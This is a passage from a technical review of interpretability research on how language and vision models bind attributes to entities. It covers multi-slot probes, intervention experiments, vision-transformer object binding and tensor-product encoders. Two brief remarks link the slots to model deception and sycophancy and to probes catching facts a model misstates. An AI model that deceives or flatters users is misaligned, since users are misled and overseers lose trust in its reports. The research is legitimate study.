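That something could be the letter itself or a pointer to it. In the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, a word could store a pointer to its partner, which worked only if the partner was in the text. Both accounts predict the reversal, because the target prompt contains both A and C. A source prompt with the letters B and D would distinguish the two accounts. A stored letter could still produce "B", but a pointer would fail because B isn't in the target prompt.

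Either way, each line's final tokens link only one letter with one option. The two pairs are still at different positions, and attention can select between them.

### The multi-slot probe

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey looked for information about two entities at a single position. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Each character's description conveys one of 15 traits through sentences such as "They wake at dawn without alarms". They took the layer 45 activations at the four full stops in each character's description. If Alice comes just before Bob, the activations at Bob's full stops might encode only his trait, or hers as well.

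A separate classifier for every combination of full stop and character could detect both traits, but it would not show whether the model uses the same code throughout the text. The multi-slot probe has a few linear classifiers, called slots, that serve all positions, and it learns which slot to use where. In outline, its prediction is a weighted mixture:

```
prediction(t, e) = r_1(t, e) · slot_1(h_t) + ... + r_K(t, e) · slot_K(h_t)
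```

Here h_t is the activation at full stop t, e is the character whose trait the probe must predict, and K is the number of slots. The routing probabilities r_k(t, e) determine how much each slot contributes.

The training does not specify what each slot should represent. Bogdan and Lindsey found that one slot reads the trait of the character the text is describing, and the other reads the trait of the character before. They call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. For example, if slot 1 is the current-entity slot, then at the full stops in Bob's description it reads Bob's trait, and slot 2 reads Alice's. At the full stops in Carol's description, which comes next, slot 1 reads Carol's trait and slot 2 reads Bob's.

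The table gives the percentage of traits that the probe named correctly, averaged over positions and characters.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

These averages look low because they include characters from much earlier in the text. If they cover every character mentioned so far, a perfect reading of the current character with random guesses for the rest would score 27 per cent, and a perfect reading of the latest two would score 46 per cent. The results for one and two slots are close to these figures, so the probe mostly recovers information about the latest two characters. A third slot mainly adds the first character in the list, who remains readable later on.

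Bogdan and Lindsey also trained the separate classifiers. These reached 50.3 per cent and showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the routing.

The two main slots read different directions, since their weights correlate at only 0.11. They also arrange the traits differently, scoring 0.34 on a measure of whether traits close together in one slot are also close together in the other. A score of 1 would mean the same arrangement.

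### What the model uses each slot for

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey ran interventions on lists of six characters. One test asked "Who came after Alice?" about lists like these, which both end with Elaine:

```
Target:  Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave.
Source:  Zed is strong. Carol is funny. Bob is cool. Alice is tall. David is brave.
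```

The answer is Bob for the target list and David for the source list. Bob's and David's sentences have the same words and positions in both lists, and only the characters before them differ. Copying the activations at those two sentences from the source into the target shifted the model's answer from "Bob" towards "David". The effect was larger for keys than for values, as we would expect if attention finds Bob through a record of which characters came before him.

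In another test, the question was whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Copying activations would not work here, because it would also copy any result the model had already computed about a conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey instead estimated a direction for each trait of the previous character by averaging activations over 1,000 lists. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool".

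Making this change in the input to the small network that works on each position separately made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. Changing the keys and values had no such effect, so the model seems to compare the two traits at Bob's own token.

The prior-entity slot had no such influence on simpler questions. In one test, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. The target list called Alice funny, and the source list called her tall. Copying the source activations at Alice's sentence into the target pushed the answer towards "yes", but copying those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. In another test, the model had to name the tall character, and again only the activations at the character's own sentence mattered.

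The naming test leaves the original pairing intact at Alice's tokens, so the model might still use the copy if the original were missing. Asking whether anyone is tall is a stricter test, because Alice was not tall in the target list. If the model had read the copied trait at Bob's tokens, its answer should have moved towards "yes".

This limitation may have little effect on the model's performance. Alice's own tokens are still available when the model reaches the question, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that models tend to defer such work until then.

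### Two subjects and one object

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to require two complete bindings at one token:

```
Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.
```

The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The words "food" and "drinks" each follow both names and both verbs. If the vector at each object were just a sum of these names and verbs, "food" and "drinks" would carry the same four items, and the model would have no basis for choosing between them.

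Even a score of 75 per cent would not show that a model had solved the problem. A model that connected each object only with the nearest name and verb would link Bob to consuming food and Alice to consuming drinks. It would answer both questions about consuming correctly and perform at chance on both questions about preparing, which gives 75 per cent on average.

On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and each did better than the weaker model tested from its family (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

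Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own pair. The vocabulary and the questions are therefore not the main difficulty. These two controls make the result more convincing than the raw scores alone, but Bogdan and Lindsey excluded replies that named neither object, which removed up to 21 per cent of the prompts for some models.

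The models also had to answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing could first split the sentence into "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which would put the pairs at separate tokens again. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often such sentences cause mistakes in ordinary use. They also cover only models available by early 2026.

It is unknown how the successful models do this. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest a model might use a separate direction for each whole pair, such as "Alice prepares", or put each pair in its own slot. It might instead spread the pairs over neighbouring tokens, with one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

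A model could also solve the task without storing either pair at "food". The first "prepares" could carry Alice's identity and a tag for the first sentence, and "food" could carry the same tag. Given "Alice" and "prepares", the model could find that verb and use its tag to retrieve "food". The open models evidently don't do this reliably, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro might, so their success doesn't establish that they hold two pairs in one vector.

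### Separate copies or a binding operation

The slots can preserve a pairing that a plain sum would lose. Let tall be (1, 0) and cool be (0, 1), and suppose an attention head copies Alice's trait to Bob's token. If the head adds the trait unchanged, the total is (1, 1) whether Alice is tall and Bob cool or the other way round. If the head writes its copy into two further numbers, the vectors differ:

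```
                              Bob's trait    copy of Alice's trait
Alice tall, Bob cool             0  1              1  0
Alice cool, Bob tall             1  0              0  1
```

Attention heads can store several bindings at one token position without any special operation for binding. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which each head copies content through its own learned matrices, which rotate it into a separate subspace. Content copied by one head and then another goes through both heads' matrices and ends up in yet another subspace. After two heads, the residual stream at one token can be a sum of eight terms, four for tokens and four for positions, and a later head can read any of them.

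*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found a similar division in the activations of trained models without using labels. Some subspaces mainly encoded the current token, and others mainly encoded the previous token or the position. The current-entity and prior-entity slots could be the same kind of arrangement, but for characters instead of single tokens.

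On this account, a slot is a copy that a fixed matrix has moved to another part of the vector. A general binding operation could attach any item to any role, but the main slots in Qwen3-32B cover only a few roles, such as "the character described now" and "the one before", and none is for "the person who prepares". If "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" both reach "food", there may be no separate slots for them, which would explain why the open models fail.

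The slots do bind in a limited sense. Alice's name and trait can both be read as belonging to the previous character, so their shared slot marks them as a pair. But the naming test found no evidence that the model uses this pairing to find the name from the trait.

The arrangement of the traits also gives evidence about how the model encodes bindings. The distances between traits would stay the same if a head simply rotated each trait vector into a new subspace, or if the model formed a tensor product of each trait with a role vector of fixed length. Bogdan and Lindsey report a similarity of 0.34, far below what we would expect from either mechanism, although estimates from fitted probes are noisy and could understate the similarity.

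*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey also worked on, found a closer match in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimated directions for 171 emotions from dialogues between two speakers. The directions for the present speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, but the similarities between emotions were highly consistent across the two sets, as if the model used one code in two roles. The match is not complete, because the directions for the other speaker also seem to include how the present speaker might react.

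Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots may be relevant to deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Both could require a model to represent what is true alongside what the user believes. This is conjecture, since their experiments included no false beliefs, opinions or lies.

They also found no slot reserved for the user or the assistant. The slots were mostly the same when the user and assistant described themselves instead of third parties. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same two sets of directions when they replaced the user and the assistant with generic characters. A method for detecting sycophancy or deception would need evidence that a slot holds someone's belief, not just a trait or emotion.

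### Information that a probe finds but the model may not use

The model uses the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's token for only some questions, but a probe that reads the copy would be equally accurate whether or not the model uses it.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a related gap in small transformers that they trained to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. At the token for D, probes recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, which suggests that the model calculates the quotient and passes it on.

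To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer tokens read from that position with those from another prompt. When the prompts differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same. When they differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotient was readable at that token, but only information about D affected the answer through these keys and values.

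The quotient was also substantially readable before training, when the weights were random. A high probe score can therefore reflect information that the network happens to preserve rather than something it has learned to encode. Running the slot probes on an untrained model as well would help to distinguish the two.

An intervention can also fail to reveal that a model uses some information if it targets the wrong pathway. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied two-layer models trained to close nested brackets. Removing the directions that encode nesting depth had almost no effect, while blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97. However, further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the depth directions help guide that attention. Bogdan and Lindsey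 would likewise have missed the comparison between neighbouring characters if they had changed only keys and values.

A token can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from it. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that changing object tokens in the middle layers altered the count, although probes recovered little count information from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those tokens, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Similarly, a character that the multi-slot probe cannot find at a token might still influence the model through a code that a linear classifier does not detect.

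The direction of a probe's weights is also a poor guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into simpler learned features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour. Similarly, the correlation of 0.11 between the slots shows that a probe can read the two characters along different directions, but the evidence that the model treats them differently comes from the interventions.

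Information the model doesn't use can still be valuable for monitoring, since Feng and colleagues found that probes can recover facts that the model misstates in its answers. But a monitor would have to distinguish the slots. Otherwise, a probe for "tall" might respond at Bob's tokens because Alice is tall, and incorrectly indicate that Bob is.

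## Binding of object features in vision and vision-language transformers

An image of a green square and a blue circle raises the same binding problem as a sentence describing it, but it has no word order that a model could use to number the pairs. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small square patches and keeps one vector for each patch, as a language model does for each token. Most objects cover several patches, so the model has to group the patches of each object as well as match each colour to its shape.

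### Patches of the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from the activations of two patches whether both lie on the same object. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled outlines of the objects. The most accurate probe was quadratic:

```
score(x, y) = xᵀ W y + b
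```

Here x and y are the activations of the two patches, and training sets the matrix W and the number b. The formula has the same form as the score that Feng and colleagues used to match names with countries. A linear probe, which gives each patch a score and adds the two, cannot detect a match. For example, if the patches of one car carry the tag +1 and those of another carry −1, the tags of two patches add up to 2 or −2 for the same car and to 0 for different cars. No single threshold separates these cases. Multiplying the tags gives 1 for the same car and −1 for different cars.

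The table compares networks of the same type and size (ViT-Large) with different training objectives.

| Model | Training objective | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Produce consistent outputs for different views of an image | 90.2 |
| Supervised model | Name the main object in an image | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3 |
| No model | Always answer "different objects" | 72.6 |

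MAE barely outperforms a baseline that always gives the same answer, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong signal. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their training objectives, although their training images also differ.

To see what the signal does, they used the probe's matrix to pick out a binding part of each activation at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple classifiers to outline the objects. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent for labelling kinds of object, and from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent for separating individual objects. Giving every patch of an object the average binding part for that object raised the overlap for individual objects to 37.0 per cent. Shuffling also increased the model's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

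The larger drop for individual objects is what we would expect from a binding signal. But shuffling also displaces anything else stored in those directions, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and task performance. Shuffling an unrelated part of the representation of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to binding.

### Distance and similar objects

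The signal is weaker for identical objects. In an image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished two identical cars, but later layers increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Probes also became worse at recovering a patch's location around layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies on location to separate objects and discards it once it is no longer useful. They prove that without position information, attention would give two identical patches identical outputs.

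An average over all pairs of patches can also hide failures at long range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested pairs from the same object at different distances in DINOv3-Large, a newer model. For the largest objects, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches at most three steps apart on the grid to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 steps apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar, so distance matters more than size. On a second collection of photographs, the probability followed

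```
P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c
```

with a length scale λ of about 5.5 patches and a floor c of about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline, while MAE had almost no signal to measure.

Some decline with distance is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The probe's confusion between objects of the same class is more informative. In DINOv2, it was 13.5 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and in DINOv3 it was 12.5 points less accurate. A simple threshold on the similarity of the activations gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points. Singal concludes that the signal remaining between distant patches reflects an object's class more than its identity. The probe may therefore group two distant patches because both are parts of chairs, even if they are different chairs.

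### Colours and shapes in a summary vector

Evidence that a model groups patches doesn't show whether it represents which colour goes with which shape. To measure this, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made images of 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, drawn from eight of each, in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Probes had to determine from the model's activations which of the 64 possible colour-shape combinations were present. Without the activations, the uncertainty about the answer was 39.9 bits, and the table gives the share that each probe removed.

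| Activations from DINOv2-Large | Probe | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3 |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9 |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 48.5 |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2 |

The summary token is an extra token that collects information about the whole image. Its single vector yields about half as much information about the pairs as the separate patches do. A model can therefore represent the pairs well across many positions but lose much of the pairing when it compresses the scene into one vector.

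The gap between the linear and quadratic probes also says something about the code. A tensor product of colour and shape, or a separate direction for each pair, would let a linear probe read the pairs, unless noise or interference among the 18 objects hid them. The quadratic probe still removed about 39 per cent of the uncertainty when Huang and colleagues made it reuse one matrix for each colour and one for each shape:

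```
score(red square) = (U_red x) · (V_square x) + b
```

One code that would fit these results binds both features to a place. Suppose a red square is at place p and a blue circle at place q, and the summary vector is

```
red ⊗ p + square ⊗ p + blue ⊗ q + circle ⊗ q
```

U_red and V_square could then both extract p, the place of the red object. If p and q have length 1 and are at right angles, the dot product is 1 for the red square and 0 for a red circle. This resembles Gayler's solution, which binds an object's properties to its own identity vector. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether the two projections contain places, and they note that their probes do not show whether the model uses the pairing.

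### Position as an index

In a vision-language model, a language model processes patch vectors from a vision transformer together with text. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, finds an object's features. Given an image and an unfinished caption, the model had to complete the caption by describing the object not yet mentioned.

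Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". If the objects swap places, the answer is still "blue", but the blue circle is now on the left. Assouel and colleagues copied the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token from the run on the swapped image into the run on the original. If a head encodes the colour, copying its output should have no effect. If it encodes the position of the object missing from the caption, copying its output should direct the model to the left, where the original image has the red square, and so make "red" more likely.

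Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In another experiment, the objects stayed in place but the missing object had different features. The heads whose copied outputs pushed the answer towards the new colour were mostly in layers 21 to 27. The model therefore seems to find the object's position first, then use it to fetch the features, much as language models use a pointer to fetch a word.

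To test the second step, Assouel and colleagues showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one shape. For each pair of grid positions, they calculated the average difference between the keys of the patches at the two positions, then added it to the keys at one position and subtracted it from the keys at the other. In layers 21 to 28, this change made the model report the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93 to 99 per cent. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

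The averages come from images with varying objects, so the difference represents places rather than particular colours or shapes. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding vectors in text in a similar way. However, all the evidence comes from one model and objects on regular grids.

The same index also appears to be involved in errors. The next table gives the share of correct descriptions of the missing object. Objects in the "distinct" images had few or no features in common, while those in the "shared" images reused a small set of colours and shapes.

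| Grid | Distinct | Shared | Shared, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

For the last column, Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from "distinct" images where the missing object was in the same place. This closed about half of the gap. The new vector effectively gives the model the right location, so the recovery suggests that many errors occur before the model fetches the features. The remaining errors may come from the fetching itself.

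### Errors in search, counting and description

Earlier behavioural tests had linked errors to shared features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now old models. In a search task that required only colour, all four models were perfect at finding a green circle among up to 50 red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone cannot explain the difference between the two tasks.

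In a scene-description task, Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. Exchanging their features could produce a yellow X that isn't there. Descriptions of scenes with more triplets contained more errors. This trend supports feature exchange only indirectly, because the error score was the number of edits needed to correct a description, which also included omissions and other mistakes.

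Counting is less direct evidence of binding. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and fell sharply from six. It was lowest when all the objects had the same colour and shape. Swapping features between identical objects would change nothing, so these errors suggest that the models had trouble distinguishing the objects, rather than that they gave one object another's colour. Text-to-image models showed a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

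Splitting a scene across several images also helped. On a task of choosing which of two pairs of objects had the same relations as a third pair, GPT-4v improved from 91 to 99 per cent when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100 per cent either way, so even in 2024 not every model had this difficulty.

The problem persists in some newer models. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for a target among 49 other objects, it directed more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. In images of single objects, the model's vectors were more similar for objects with a feature in common. These similarities correlated at 0.93 with those expected if the model reuses codes for colours and shapes, and at 0.63 with those expected if each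 combination has its own code. Reusing codes helps a model handle new combinations but makes similar objects easier to confuse.

They then fine-tuned two versions of the model. One answered immediately, and the other first wrote the coordinates, shape and colour of each object. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the version that wrote coordinates performed well when the image contained several targets. After training on images with up to ten objects, that version could count 11 to 15, whereas the accuracy of the immediate answers fell to 0 per cent at larger counts. On real photographs, both versions struggled even with object counts that were in their training data.

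Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates or gave the coordinates after each description. Writing the coordinates immediately before the description worked best, so the extra text does not account for the whole improvement. Putting the coordinates first gives the model an explicit place from which to read the features. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to point, replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The heads responsible were in layer 19.

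The fine-tuning results also held for Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. These are small open models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest models of 2026 would perform.

### Indices and confusion in images and text

Qwen2-VL's place index and the binding vectors in text both let a model find an item without first knowing its content. In text, the index largely follows the order in which items are mentioned rather than their token positions, while in an image the index is the item's position.

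Similar items cause confusion in both text and images, but not necessarily for the same reason. In long lists, language models often choose a neighbouring group because the indices for nearby groups overlap. In images, the index represents a place, but it becomes less distinct when objects share features, possibly because the model uses features to find the place. If a caption mentions a green triangle and the image also contains a green X, a partial match could return a mixture of both places. Errors should then favour objects that share a feature with the target, wherever they are. If the confusion instead comes from overlap between nearby places, errors should favour the target's neighbours, even those with a different colour and shape.

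## Tensor-product structure in learned representations

A single vector representing a whole scene or sentence could preserve which attribute belongs to which entity by using a tensor product, which multiplies each component of an entity's vector by each component of its attribute's vector. Such a code is hard to recognise in a trained network because training can stretch, rotate and compress these products until no single number in the activation corresponds to any one of them.

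Researchers test for tensor-product structure with tensor product encoders, which try to construct a network's activation from a list of entity-attribute pairs, and tensor product probes, which try to recover the pairs from the activation. Either method can succeed even when the network uses an unrelated direction for every pair, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the pairs share any structure.

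### Building an activation from pairs

The encoder computes

```
h = W · vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + ...) + b
```

Here f₁ is the vector for the first filler, r₁ is the vector for its role, and f₁r₁ᵀ is their tensor product. The operation vec flattens the sum of these products into one long vector, which the matrix W and the constant b map to a vector the same length as the network's activation. The experimenter chooses the filler-role pairs. For "the actor will see the chef", they are actor and subject, see and verb, and chef and object. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring h as close as possible to the real activation, while the network itself stays fixed.

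In the main test, the experimenter replaces the real activation with h and measures how often the network's output is still correct. This rate is the substitution accuracy. R² instead measures the share of the variation in the activations that h reproduces.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single running state. The networks read up to six digits, and a decoder then produced an output from the final state of 60 numbers. The table gives the substitution accuracy for several choices of role: the digit's position from the left, from the right or from both ends, its two neighbouring digits, or a single role shared by all digits, which amounts to an unordered sum.

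| Task | Left | Right | Both ends | Neighbours | Unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse them | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best roles depend on the task. Reversing a list requires information about how far each digit is from the end, and roles that count from the right work almost perfectly, while roles that count from the left fail. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and the unordered sum does nearly as well as any other scheme.

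The method can also fail. For a network that both read and wrote the digits in two directions, no choice of roles gave a substitution accuracy above 0.18 on copying. That network copied only 83 per cent of sequences correctly, so its representations may not have had a consistent structure to find.

Sentence encoders of the time gave weaker evidence of tensor-product structure. For InferSent, the error of the fit, relative to a fit on random vectors, was 0.19 with an unordered sum of word vectors and 0.16 with the best role scheme. A close fit to a sentence vector can therefore come mostly from which words the sentence contains.

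### What a good fit establishes

Suppose a network's state is a sum of one vector for each pair, but these vectors have nothing in common. "Cat as subject" might be (3, 1), "cat as object" (0, 2), "dog as subject" (1, 1) and "dog as object" (5, 0). An encoder can still reproduce all four exactly. If cat and subject are both (1, 0), and dog and object are both (0, 1), the tensor product of a word and a role has a single 1, in a different cell for each pair. W can then turn each cell into whatever vector the network happens to use:

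```
       cat, subject   cat, object   dog, subject   dog, object

W  =        3              0              1              5
            1              2              1              0
```

The same construction works for any additive code if the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. The main fits by McCoy and colleagues in 2018, and those by Zhang and McCoy on newer models in 2026, met both conditions.

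| Fit | Fillers | Dimensions per filler | Roles | Dimensions per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2018 (positions from one end) | 10 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Digit sequences, 2026 | 20 | 64 | 6 | 64 |
| Sentences in embedding models, 2026 | 82 | 128 | 3 | 4 |
| Sentences in language models, 2026 | 82 | 256 | 3 | 4 |

The 82 words are 77 nouns, which occur only as subjects and objects, and 5 verbs, which occur only as verbs, so only 159 word-role pairs appear. A 128-by-4 grid has 512 cells, so the encoder could reproduce 159 unrelated vectors exactly. Zhang and McCoy deliberately gave the roles enough dimensions for their vectors to be independent, which exact unbinding requires. But this also means that a good fit cannot show whether the roles are related.

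A good fit does establish additivity, which means that the contribution of one pair does not depend on the others. This is a real constraint. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which extends the 2018 method to transformers, point out that if letters have left-to-right roles, the vectors for lists must satisfy

```
QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ
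```

Many networks could violate this equation, so a successful fit is not guaranteed. But the equation holds for any representation that adds up one vector per symbol-position pair, because the vectors for "Q first" and "S second" cancel whatever their values. Satisfying it therefore doesn't show that the vectors for Q in first place and Q in second place have anything in common.

Evidence of that has to come from an encoder with too few dimensions to treat every pair separately, from pairs left out of the fitting, or from the geometry of the learned vectors. The first of these is easiest to understand by rewriting the formula. If the role vectors are independent, the contribution of a pair becomes

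```
W · vec(f rᵀ) = W_r f
```

so each role has its own matrix W_r, which maps the shared filler vector into the activation. This is also what an attention head does when it copies content into a separate slot. A tensor product with independent roles and a set of linear slots are the same kind of code. Giving the ten digits fewer than ten dimensions tests whether all the slots arrange the digits in the same way, up to a linear transformation. Giving the six positions fewer than six dimensions tests whether the slots themselves overlap or have a common structure.

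The 2018 study did both in an appendix for a network that reversed digits. The grid size is fixed at 60 cells for every row in the table.

| Dimensions per digit | Dimensions per position | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.14 |

When the ten digits are represented in only three dimensions, the output is still right for 82 per cent of sequences, so the network seems to arrange the digits in much the same way at every position. But accuracy falls as soon as the positions are given fewer dimensions than there are positions. These results are consistent with a separate slot for each position and a common layout of digits within the slots. They are better evidence of shared structure than the near-perfect scores in the main experiments, although they come from a single type of small recurrent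 network.

The fit doesn't identify the binding operation either. McCoy and colleagues replaced the tensor product with an elementwise product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors. With roles counted from the right, accuracy was 0.62 at 20 dimensions and 0.99 at 60. With 60 dimensions, an elementwise product can reserve ten numbers for each of the six positions, so it can also give every pair its own number.

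### Digits and sentences

Zhang and McCoy repeated the digit experiment with sequences of exactly six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. They trained plain, GRU and LSTM recurrent networks, one of each kind to copy the sequence and one to reverse it. GRUs and LSTMs have learned gates that control what the state keeps. Across the six networks, the average substitution accuracy was 99.97 per cent and the average R² was 0.94.

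For the plain network that reversed sequences, the decoder produced the right output every time even though R² was only 0.83. About a sixth of the variation in the network's state evidently didn't affect the output.

They also tested additivity without an encoder, using analogies such as

```
⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩
```

where the brackets stand for the network's state after reading a sequence. The second and third sequences differ only in the middle digit, so their difference should replace 1 with 5 in the first. The nearest state was the correct one in 99.2 per cent of cases. As with the letters, any additive code would pass.

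Zhang and McCoy tested six transformers on sentences of the form "the linguist will visit the chef". They measured how well an encoder with the three pairs could reproduce a model's single vector for the whole sentence. Three of the models were embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The other three were language models, for which the sentence vector was the final-layer vector at the full stop.

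| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

The lower scores are informative because the encoder could represent any additive code. Only the subject, verb and object vary in these sentences, so they completely determine the activation. If training found the best fit, the 26 to 36 per cent of the variation left unexplained in the language models must depend on combinations of words. Otherwise, part of it could come from imperfect training.

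Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because training never optimised the full stop to represent the sentence. The choice of layer also matters, since the fitted vector is the final layer's output, which is used only to predict the next token. Later tokens can attend to what each layer receives as input but not to this output, so a language model cannot use the fitted vector to answer a later question about who visited whom.

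Zhang and McCoy report no fit with an unordered sum for comparison, which leaves open how much of the R² comes from the identity of the words alone. The probes that they built from the encoder partly answer this. Building a probe takes three steps:

1. Invert W approximately, to turn the activation back into a grid.
2. Unbind one role, such as the subject.
3. Compare the result with the vector for each word.

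All three are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe that needs no separate training. An encoder that recorded only which two nouns occurred would not distinguish the subject from the object, so a probe on it would be right about half the time. The table shows how often each probe predicted the right word.

| Model | Role | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
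| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The encoder has therefore captured the pairing as well as the words. Zhang and McCoy further suggest that probes for different roles draw on shared filler representations, because the construction reuses one set of word vectors. This doesn't follow with 128 dimensions for 82 words, because the encoder could keep an unrelated vector for each pair in W and still yield a working probe for every role. The same objection applies to the sparse autoencoders they constructed in a similar way.

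W usually compresses its input, so inverting it should not work in general. In the digit networks, W maps 4,096 numbers to 256, or to 512 for the LSTMs. The inversion may succeed because only 120 pairs of token and position occur, and sums of 120 vectors fit into a space of 256 dimensions. Zhang and McCoy likewise suspect that the grids do not fill their whole space, but they offer no full explanation. Their result also depended heavily on how they damped small values in the inverse.

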